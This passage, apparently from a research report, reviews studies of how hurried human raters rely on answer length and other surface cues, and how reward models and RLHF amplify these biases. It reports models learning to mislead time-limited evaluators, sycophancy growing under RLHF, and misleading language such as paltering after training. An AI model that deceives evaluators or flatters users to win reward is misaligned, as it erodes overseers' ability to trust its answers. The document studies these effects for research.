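Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small chatbot with a penalty for every word it wrote. Its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%, while its expressed confidence rose slightly. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy unchanged. This was one small model, but the result is a reason not to assume that the shorter of two answers is the more careful one.

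Length can also be a bad sign. Lamparth and colleagues point to research in which models produced longer answers, with more qualifications and elaboration, when their uncertainty was higher, and in which wordier answers were less complete than concise ones. A 900-word answer could therefore reflect thorough coverage or the model's uncertainty, and a rater has to read it to find out which.

Arena's style control estimates how much differences in length and formatting shift people's votes, then ranks the models as if their answers had been alike in both. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described the method in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). According to Lamparth and colleagues, length was a dominant style factor in the votes, and controlling for it substantially changed the order of the models.

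Adjusting for length stops a model from climbing the rankings through length alone, but it can also take away credit that a model deserves. If one model's answers are longer because they include exceptions that the others leave out, the adjustment will attribute some of the votes the model earned for those exceptions to length, because it doesn't measure what the extra words were for.

Experiments can do better, but each kind tests something different. Padding an answer shows whether people like extra words that carry no information. Making the better answer the shorter one shows how much people's preference for it depends on its being longer. Neither shows whether raters would accept a false answer because it is long, since Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the facts the same and Yang and colleagues had no separate measure of accuracy.

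To find that out, researchers could write four versions of the same answer. In the backup example, the plan could give either the right copying time or the wrong one, in either 450 or 900 words. Three comparisons would then be informative:

- **Short and right against long and right.** This shows how much raters like the longer plan when both are accurate.
- **Short and right against short and wrong.** This shows how often they notice the mistake when length is no help.
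- **Short and right against long and wrong.** This shows whether length can make up for the mistake.

The third comparison most resembles the choice between answers A and B. If raters picked the right answer 80% of the time when both were short but only 55% of the time when the wrong one was long, length would have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. That would be a bias under any definition, even if the longer plan was more pleasant to read.

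### Catching mistakes in short and long explanations

One small experiment comes close to testing how length affects people's ability to notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI model's explanation and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight of the explanations were correct. For the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. Participants had to say whether each response was correct.

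The researchers sorted the explanations into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals for the wrong explanations.

| Length of explanation | Wrong explanations caught | Correct explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

Participants accepted 75% of the wrong explanations in the short group, 46% in the medium group and 69% in the long group, even though they earned $70 an hour and many had jobs that involved analysis. They didn't need outside knowledge to catch the errors, because each conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. One participant noticed that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end".

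The advantage of medium length is much less certain. The seven wrong explanations were split among three groups, with only two or three in each, so one unusually easy problem could produce most of the difference. Friedman and colleagues adjusted for differences in difficulty, but they didn't show the same mistake at different lengths. The confidence intervals for medium and long explanations also overlap.

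Even the "long" explanations had at most 150 words, a quarter of the length of the average answer on Arena, and participants judged them one at a time. A developer therefore can't use the finding to decide whether to show raters 300 words or 900. But it is a reason to doubt that shortening answers always helps, because a very short explanation may leave out the steps that would expose the mistake.

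Longer explanations also take more time to read, and the experiment neither measured reading time nor held it constant. People may have missed errors in the long explanations because there was more text to read, because they grew tired, or because they spent too little time on each one.

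## Whether more time makes judgements more accurate

Hurried raters miss errors, but they might miss them with more time too. Most studies of surface cues didn't vary how much time raters had, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from hurry.

Recorded times don't show whether extra time improves accuracy either, because people take longer over difficult items. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from about 2,500 people who sorted small, blurry pictures into categories such as frogs and trucks, with no time limit. About 95% of them spent longer on the pictures they got wrong than on the ones they got right. The hardest pictures took the most time and were also the easiest to get wrong, so looking longer probably didn't cause the mistakes. Researchers have to control the time themselves to find out what effect it has, and a few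 have done so.

### Time limits for judging relevance

The best-known result on time limits comes from *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), in which crowdworkers judged how relevant documents were to a search topic. The paper reports that time limits improved the judgements, and that the best ones came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full, and the details change what the result means.

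In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India had no time limit and typically took 13 seconds per document. The researchers combined several workers' judgements by majority vote and compared the results with expert labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers.

Another experiment used the same documents and let workers answer at any time up to a limit of 15 or 30 seconds. Their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.50, so the limit made almost no difference on this measure.

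The clear improvement came when each document stayed on screen for an exact time, from 6 to 50 seconds, and workers couldn't move on early. The American workers reached 0.61 at 30 seconds, and the Indian workers reached 0.53 at 25 seconds. An exact time sets a minimum as well as a maximum. Workers with no limit had typically taken 13 seconds, so a fixed 30 seconds made most people look for longer than they would have chosen to. Maddalena suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers, but the minimum may have helped more than the maximum.

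The peak at 25 to 30 seconds is also less sharp than it first appears. The experiment kept the total viewing time per document constant, so 25 workers judged each document at 6 seconds but only three did at 50 seconds. Having fewer votes could explain part of the drop at the longest times. With three workers at every setting, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off. The runs with and without time limits also took place separately, so differences between the workers may have affected the results.

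Later laboratory studies found little effect in either direction. In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (2018), Rahbariasl gave 48 people limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per document. Half of the documents were relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Material shown | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 69% | 70% | 72% |
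| One paragraph, chosen by software | 72% | 71% | 73% |

Quadrupling the time raised accuracy by three percentage points at most, and chance could explain the difference. People did as well with one well-chosen paragraph in 15 seconds as with the whole document in 60. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), which used the same limits with 60 participants, also found that a 15-second limit sped up judging without significantly affecting its quality. Participants liked summaries with a 60-second limit best, so a longer limit may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

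### Judging arguments about an unread story

Relevance is a fairly simple judgement. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, set a task closer to comparing two AI answers. Judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long passage, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. They had 90 seconds and worked in three conditions:

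- **Passage only.** Judges could search the story but had no other help.
- **Passage and quotations.** They also saw short extracts that a human writer had picked to support each answer. Clicking on an extract took them to its place in the story.
- **Passage, quotations and arguments.** They also saw a short written case for each answer.

Judges were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. They scored 63% to 70% with the passage alone, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answers. The arguments didn't help, even though judges earned a bonus for each correct choice and learned immediately whether they had been right.

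Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits in earlier rounds with a smaller group of judges. They started at 60 seconds, then raised the limit to 90 and later 120 seconds for some questions. Accuracy rose very little, and most of the gain came when judges had only the passage. Judges tended to do slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

Time may still matter for this task. At an average reading speed, the whole story takes about 21 minutes, so a judge can read about 5% of it in 60 seconds and 10% in 120 seconds, the longest limit. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been too short. Some of the changes in the limit also came between rounds, so practice or different questions could have hidden a small effect.

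The quotations helped more than the extra seconds did, probably because they saved judges from having to search. But the number of quotations also gave judges another surface cue. When judges also saw arguments, each additional quotation made them about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Every ten extra words in an argument added 1.2 points, although the arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length. These figures come from the main experiment, where everyone had 90 seconds, so we can't tell from them whether people rely less on such cues when they have more time.

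### Ten or thirty minutes to weigh sources

A larger increase in time had a clearer benefit. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the local water. They had seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. In an earlier trial without a limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average.

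The researchers also randomly varied access to an AI chatbot that could answer questions about the documents. Participants could use it for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. After the essay, they rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and position on the settlement.

Averaged across the four groups, people with 10 minutes got about 35% of these ratings right and people with 30 minutes got 43%. For trustworthiness alone, the figures were 32% and 39%. The size of the effect can be worked out from the reported statistics:

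Partial eta squared = F ÷ (F + degrees of freedom) = 23.29 ÷ (23.29 + 381) = 0.058

The time limit accounted for about 6% of the variation in overall scores that the other measured factors didn't explain. The same calculation gives about 3% for trustworthiness. Tripling the time produced real but modest gains, and people with 30 minutes still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

Part of the gain may come from people reading more of the documents rather than judging them better, because an unread document counted as a wrong rating. The result is still useful, since a rater who hasn't finished both AI answers would also benefit from time to read them.

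Extra time raised the essay scores less when people had the chatbot throughout. The scores counted valid arguments and references to the documents, with deductions for errors. The average rose from 2.75 with 10 minutes to 5.76 with 30 for people without the chatbot, but only from 3.49 to 4.71 for people who had it throughout. Zhi and colleagues suggest that starting with an AI's answers may limit people's own thinking, so they benefit less from the extra time. Raters always start with an AI's answers, so if the same thing happens to them, extra time will help them less than it would help someone researching the question from scratch.

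### Why items have different curves

The best amount of time also depends on the item. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015), workers decided whether a web link matched a name in a news story. The researchers looked closely at 13 correct links, each with more than ten judgements. Workers who took longer were clearly more accurate on three of the links and clearly less accurate on two. For the other eight, there was no strong relationship between time and accuracy.

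For example, most people can match "Switzerland" to a page about Switzerland at a glance, and the best judgements took between 5 and 20 seconds. "Southern Avenue" could refer to many places, so a careful worker may have to open the page. A single time limit would be too long for "Switzerland" and perhaps too short for "Southern Avenue".

These workers chose their own pace. The slow ones may have been confused or doing something else, so the downward curves don't show that extra time made anyone worse. Lim and colleagues controlled the time in an experiment where 30 people identified dog breeds from photographs. With two easily confused breeds counted as one, average accuracy was 88% after a tenth of a second, 98% after one second and 96% after two and a half. Participants had studied the breeds beforehand and the photograph contained everything they needed, so they needed only about a second.

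When extra time makes no difference, raters may already have had enough, or they may have needed far more. People who saw a dog for one second or for two and a half probably had enough time in both cases, while people who had 60 or 120 seconds for a 5,000-word story probably had too little in both. The two explanations lead to opposite decisions about how much time to allow.

### What is holding the rater back

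More time helps only if a lack of time stops the rater from finding the error. The rater may instead lack knowledge, access to evidence or a reason to make the effort.

Google's contract raters clearly had too little time, since some had 60 seconds for subjects that needed hours of research. Most of the lawyers described earlier stopped well before their 20 minutes were up, so a longer limit would probably have changed nothing. The relevance workers who took 13 seconds at their own pace also seem to have stopped early, and they did better when they had to keep looking.

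Lack of knowledge is harder to fix. In the backup example, a rater who doesn't know the difference between bits and bytes can use the extra time to divide two trillion by 100 million and get 20,000 seconds, which matches answer A's five and a half hours. This check would make the rater more confident in the wrong answer. Raters in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, covered in the next section, also used all their time and still made mistakes.

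Even an expert may lack the evidence needed to check a claim, such as one about a company's internal test results when the results aren't available. In the experiment on long stories, the evidence was available but hard to find, and quotations made it easier to find.

A simple calculation shows how these limits change the value of time. Take the earlier pair of 500-word answers, in which one of the 40 claims is false and decides which answer is better. Reading, checking and deciding take as long as before, and a rater who doesn't find the error guesses. The table compares four raters:

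| Rater | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 86 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks only time | 50% | 56% | 65% | 100% |
| Can look up only half of the claims | 50% | 56% | 65% | 75% |
| Recognises only half of the errors when checking | 50% | 53% | 58% | 75% |
| Stops after 15 minutes | 50% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

The second row assumes that the rater knows which claims can be looked up and starts with those. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but the pattern should hold more widely. At five minutes all four raters are guessing, so a developer can't tell them apart by their accuracy, but by 86 minutes the differences are large. Only the first rater would reach full accuracy with more time alone. The second also needs better sources, the third needs training or a different subject, and the fourth needs a reason to continue.

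The table also shows why small increases in time can fail to improve accuracy. Going from one minute to two, or from three to five, gives none of these raters enough time for a single check. A company could double or triple a very short time limit, see no improvement in its labels and wrongly conclude that its raters already had enough time.

### Thirty seconds for a document, 43 minutes for an answer

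The 25 to 30 seconds that worked best for judging relevance is a poor guide to how long raters need to compare AI answers. At an average speed, a person can read about 120 words in 30 seconds. That is often enough to judge relevance, because the rater only has to work out what a document is about and can do so from the document alone.

One of the topics in Maddalena's experiments was ultraviolet damage to the eyes. A worker could often judge relevance by looking for passages that mentioned both sunlight and eyes. Suppose a rater instead has to check a 500-word AI answer on the same subject, which may state which kinds of ultraviolet light ordinary glass blocks, how much exposure is harmful and which diseases result. The rater can see at once that the answer is relevant, but has to check other sources to find out whether its claims are true.

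Fully checking and judging an answer with 20 checkable claims takes about 43 minutes: two to read it, 40 to check the claims and one to decide. That is 86 times as long as the 30-second judgement, and it covers only one of the two answers being compared. An expert would need much less time, but 30 seconds isn't enough even to read the answer.

In the relevance experiments, agreement with the experts was lowest for the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena concludes that strict time limits may suit general topics better than technical or scientific ones.

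### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned raters different amounts of time to compare long AI answers and then measured how much they relied on surface cues. The relevance studies varied time but had raters make a simpler judgement. The study of arguments measured the effect of length but not whether that effect depended on time. Friedman and colleagues tested how well people caught mistakes in short and long explanations but didn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time.

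An experiment to settle the matter could use pairs of answers averaging about 500 words, one correct and the other with a single planted false claim that makes it clearly worse. The wrong answer would be longer and more polished in half of the pairs, and the right answer would be in the other half. Experts would confirm that the answers contained no other important errors.

Researchers would randomly assign raters 5, 15, 30 or 90 minutes per pair and pay them all the same hourly rate. Half could submit early and half would have to stay for the full time, which would separate the effect of a maximum time from that of a minimum. They would also record how long each rater worked and which sources the rater opened.

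Reliance on the cue would then be easy to measure:

Reliance on the cue = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer − accuracy when it favours the wrong one

Suppose raters with five minutes chose the right answer in 80% of pairs where it was longer and 40% of pairs where it was shorter. If this gap of 40 percentage points fell to 10 with 90 minutes, extra time would have made raters rely much less on length. If accuracy instead rose equally for both kinds of pair, raters would be finding more errors but still favouring longer answers as much as before.

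Further groups of raters could test the other explanations. One group would get a link to the exact page that settles each claim, one would be experts in the subject, and one would earn a bonus for correct choices. If links improved accuracy more than an extra hour did, poor access to evidence would be the main problem.

The basic version of the experiment would cost about $26,000, roughly a twentieth of the $500,000 labelling contract that Lambert describes as small. This assumes about 1,730 hours of work at $15 an hour. Researchers would collect about 370 independent judgements of each kind of pair at each time limit, which would give them a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 65%. Testing both rules about submitting early with the same precision would double the cost, and the further groups, the expert checks and repeated judgements by the same rater would add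 more.

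## What models learn from hurried labels

Developers train models on labels from raters who could check only part of what they read. If those raters share even a slight preference for a surface cue, collecting more labels won't remove that preference, and training a chatbot on the resulting reward model can make the cue much more common in its answers.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

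Suppose that raters respond to only two things, quality and length. We can then write their choices as:

Log-odds of preferring A = (quality weight × A's lead in quality) + (length weight × A's lead in length)

The odds are the share of raters who pick A divided by the share who pick B. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so zero means an even split. Reward models commonly use the same kind of formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds. With enough labels, a reward model will therefore learn both weights, including the one for length.

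One unit of length is a typical difference in length between two answers. If 60% of raters pick the longer of two equally good answers that differ by one unit, the odds of picking the longer one are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the length weight is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41.

A developer who distrusts single labels might ask five independent raters and keep the majority verdict. The longer answer wins if three, four or all five of them pick it:

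0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The majority therefore picks the longer answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 raters would pick it 85% of the time. A larger panel measures raters' preference more precisely but doesn't correct it. If the raters had chosen at random, the longer answer would win half the time regardless of the panel's size.

Time pressure can do harm even if it doesn't increase raters' preference for length, because it can reduce the weight they give to quality. The table compares careful and hurried raters who give length the same weight. In the last three rows, the better answer is one unit higher in quality but one unit shorter.

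| | Careful raters | Hurried raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two equally long answers | 80% | 55% |
| Pick the longer of two equally good answers | 60% | 60% |
| One rater picks the better, shorter answer | 73% | 45% |
| A majority of five picks it | 87% | 40% |
| A model that always selects the top-scored answer picks it | 100% | 0% |

Adding raters improves the careful group's labels but worsens the hurried group's. Selecting by score widens the difference further, because even a tiny lead in score always decides the pair. Even with the careful group's weights, a worse answer gets the higher score if it is more than 3.4 units longer, and a chatbot in training can learn to write answers that long.

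A bias can skew preference data even if only some raters have it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which 20% of labels come from raters whose working conditions shift their choices by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%, however many labels the developer collects. The example concerns raters distressed by disturbing material, but the same arithmetic applies to raters who are short of time.

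Shared working conditions also make a bias harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters if the choices within each group have a correlation of only 0.1. A developer who treats all 1,000 as independent could greatly overestimate the evidence for a preference.

### How training strengthens a slight preference

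Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train the chatbot through RLHF. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to how it wrote before. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength), so weakening the penalty increases the effect of even a small score gap.

The next table applies this to two equally good answers that the chatbot was at first equally likely to write, assuming the reward model has learned the length weight exactly.

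| Who or what chooses | How often the longer answer wins |
|---|---|
| One rater | 60% |
| Majority of five raters | 68% |
| RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.5 | 69% |
| RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1 | 98% |
| Always selecting the top-scored answer | 100% |

A real reward model's scores contain other errors, so the last figure would be "nearly every time". Even so, a preference that 40% of raters didn't share has become almost universal.

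Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training amplifies a trait. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but their main proof covers any measurable trait, including length. A trait becomes more common when it is over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the chatbot's answers hardly vary in that trait, training has little to amplify.

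They also show that a count of wins can mislead. Raters might slightly favour the longer answer in most pairs but firmly reject a few heavily padded answers. Those few one-sided results can outweigh the many narrow ones, so the reward model may score longer answers lower on average.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scored answer from a larger number of candidates led to more agreement with the mistake on those questions and less on the others.

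### People accepted more wrong answers after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how this affects human judgement. People with a time limit judged answers a model gave before and after RLHF. They marked one answer at a time as correct or incorrect, so the researchers could calculate a false positive rate.

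One task used questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between a right and a wrong answer and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Reading the whole passage at an average speed would take about 15 minutes.

In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a programming problem. They could run the program on test cases they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

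The pay encouraged accuracy. Evaluators of the passage questions earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, or $60 and $30 an hour if they used the full three minutes. The programmers earned $9 for a correct decision with full confidence, and as little as $1 for a confident mistake. Google's contract raters reportedly earned much less.

Wen and colleagues trained the models with three sources of reward. For the passage questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

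| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers to passage questions, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. They also approved more answers overall, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, although the share of correct answers barely rose. The trained models had generally become better at making wrong answers look right.

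Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people either.

The researchers also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. This improved accuracy, and both approval and the false positive rate rose far less than before. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

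The study is only indirect evidence about hurried labels, because its time limits applied to the people who tested the models. The people who judged similar arguments had no time limit, and Arena voters choose their own pace. The programming reward is the closest to a hurried rater, because it represents someone who tries two easy test cases and stops.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later checked the code and found a more serious problem, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

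The training code cut each passage, usually a story, to 482 tokens, or about 360 words. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, it classified about 86% to 88% of the examples as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't compare it with the passage.

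A model in that position can learn to sound right even though it can't learn to answer most questions correctly. Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used Arena votes. They switched to a newer model that could process a whole story, gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model, and had the chatbot argue before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

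The critics then withheld the missing information again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which confirms that the stories mattered a lot. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done in the original setup. The newer model or the new prompts may therefore account for part of the difference, but the critics didn't test those two changes separately.

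The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, since people who judge AI answers in practice also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions the limits. That last point is slightly overstated, because the paper's appendix lists the training inputs and the story isn't among them, though nothing draws attention to the omission.

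The reply is reasonable for the reward model. A rater with three minutes and a story that takes fifteen to read can't check much either, so a reward model without the story is an extreme version of a real problem. The reply is less convincing for the chatbot, because even perfect labels can't teach it to answer questions about a story it hasn't seen, and a developer would normally try to avoid training on such examples.

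The critics did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models still stands. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produced those models no longer holds, at least for the passage questions, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to what happens in a well-run company.

The programming result is somewhat more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete. However, the experiment cut off roughly a third of them and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits.

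Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and other work partly supports this. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but four kinds of misleading language became more common on a test called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Weasel words are vague, so the model wasn't simply learning to sound certain.

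### What reward models have learned to prefer

Researchers can also study what a reward model scores highly without using a chatbot. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset the kinds of rewritten pairs described earlier. People had chosen the longer version in about 34% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in about 60%. Across the five features in the study (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery), people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

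The evidence that the reward models exaggerated a preference in their training labels varies by feature. For lists, the models chose the structured version in 89.5% of test pairs, compared with a win rate of 65.5% in the training labels, but people shown the test pairs chose it almost as often as the models did.

Jargon is a better example because it had only a slight advantage in the training labels and people mostly rejected it in the test pairs, yet the reward models often scored it higher. They had apparently learned to reward technical words in general from a weak correlation that may have made sense for technical questions.

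The reward models' bias towards longer answers is harder to explain. People disliked padding in the test pairs, and length was related to human choices in much the same way in the training sample. Some of a reward model's bias may therefore come from how it learns rather than from its raters, so better labels alone might not remove it.

Not all reward models favour length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171. They also had a model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the correct answer first equally often at either length.

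The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but much better when the correct answer was the longer one. It was evidently responding to the extra words. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was the longer one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

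### Corrections that work on one cue

Developers can correct a reward model after training it. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers and took the average difference as a direction that represents length. They then removed the activity along that direction before the model calculated its score. In the oldest model they tested, the correlation between length and score on a broad set of answers fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

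This did little harm on other tests. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, slipped from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model chose one of 64 solutions to a math problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. That gain is small, but giving less weight to length at least didn't make the chosen solutions worse on average.

The same method reduced the penalty for hedging described earlier. After the correction, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want.

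The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Once a reward model has learned that agreement usually goes with a good answer, it is hard to remove only the harmful part of what it learned.

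Another approach is to retrain the reward model on examples in which the cue loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers that lacked a given feature, such as wordiness or jargon, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of test pairs before retraining and 32.5% afterwards.

Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, while disagreement about length fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models' preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's and the correction made it too weak. Disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for a similar reason. Always treating a cue as bad is a mistake where people have good reason to like it.

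### When the bias moves to another cue

A correction can also reduce the bias it targets and still leave the chatbot worse. In the experiment described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues penalised a small chatbot for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got more general-knowledge questions wrong. They call this reward bias substitution, because training pressure moves from the corrected cue to another one.

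We can see how this works by adding a third weight, for confident tone, to the model of raters. Suppose that longer answers tend to sound less confident, since hedges take up words. If the traits are roughly normally distributed and measured in standard units, training pushes on confidence in proportion to:

Confidence weight + (correlation between length and confidence × length weight)

With both weights at 0.4 and a correlation of −0.5, the push towards confidence is 0.2, because the liking for length partly offsets the liking for confidence. If the developer removes the length weight, the push doubles to 0.4. If the developer overcorrects and sets the length weight to −0.4, the push rises to 0.6. A length penalty like this would encourage a chatbot to drop sentences such as answer B's warning, in the backup example, that the copy may take longer.

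A preference for short answers could also favour sycophantic ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the post. However, the penalised chatbot didn't become measurably more sycophantic.

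Such side effects are easy to miss. The penalised chatbot's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have seen shorter answers and no apparent harm. But the chatbot did worse when it had to produce answers itself, and its stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem is more general. Testers can't tell from any score calculated on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it or went too far, even if they know the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the answers the chatbot later writes, which testers can't predict from the test set.

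One published correction for length cut the average correlation between length and score across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chatbot's answers are compared with its other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, one reward model's picks became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

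Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the answers a chatbot produced or selected, but their developers hadn't measured enough other traits to rule out a shift. The developers of the remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on those answers. The methods may still work, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

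To test a corrected reward model, a developer would have to use it to train a chatbot or select the chatbot's answers, then measure accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting chatbots, since the same correction can help one and harm another. The same test would apply to newer methods, such as *BiasReducer* (2026).

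Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction for sycophancy, a penalty just large enough to keep sycophancy from becoming more common than it was before RLHF. In theory, this changes the rest of the chatbot's behaviour as little as possible. They haven't tested it in full training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Length is far easier to detect, but a penalty that only holds length steady would do nothing about confident tone.

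These corrections also can't replace the checking that raters didn't do. In the earlier example, hurried raters had a quality weight of only 0.20 and a length weight of 0.41. If a developer removes the length weight, the quality weight is still 0.20, and any other cue with a weight of 0.41 can outweigh it as length did. The careful raters' quality weight was 1.39, so the same cue would change the result only if one answer's lead on that cue were more than three times as large as the other answer's lead in quality.

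## How to tell whether a set of labels rests on surface cues

A developer who corrects a reward model for length may still have labels from raters who checked very little, so it makes sense to audit the labels before training on them. The six tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three need only the answers, the choices and the logged times, and the last three need new judgements. No single test is conclusive, because each worrying result can have an innocent explanation.

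| Test | Worrying result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logged time against reading time | The rater had too little time to read the pair | One answer was clearly bad from its first line |
| 2. Time against length, for each rater | Time barely rises with length | The deciding difference usually came early |
| 3. A rule that uses length alone | The rule predicts far more than half of the labels | The longer answers were better |
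| 4. A regression that includes quality | Length, formatting or tone matters at equal quality | The quality ratings missed some real quality |
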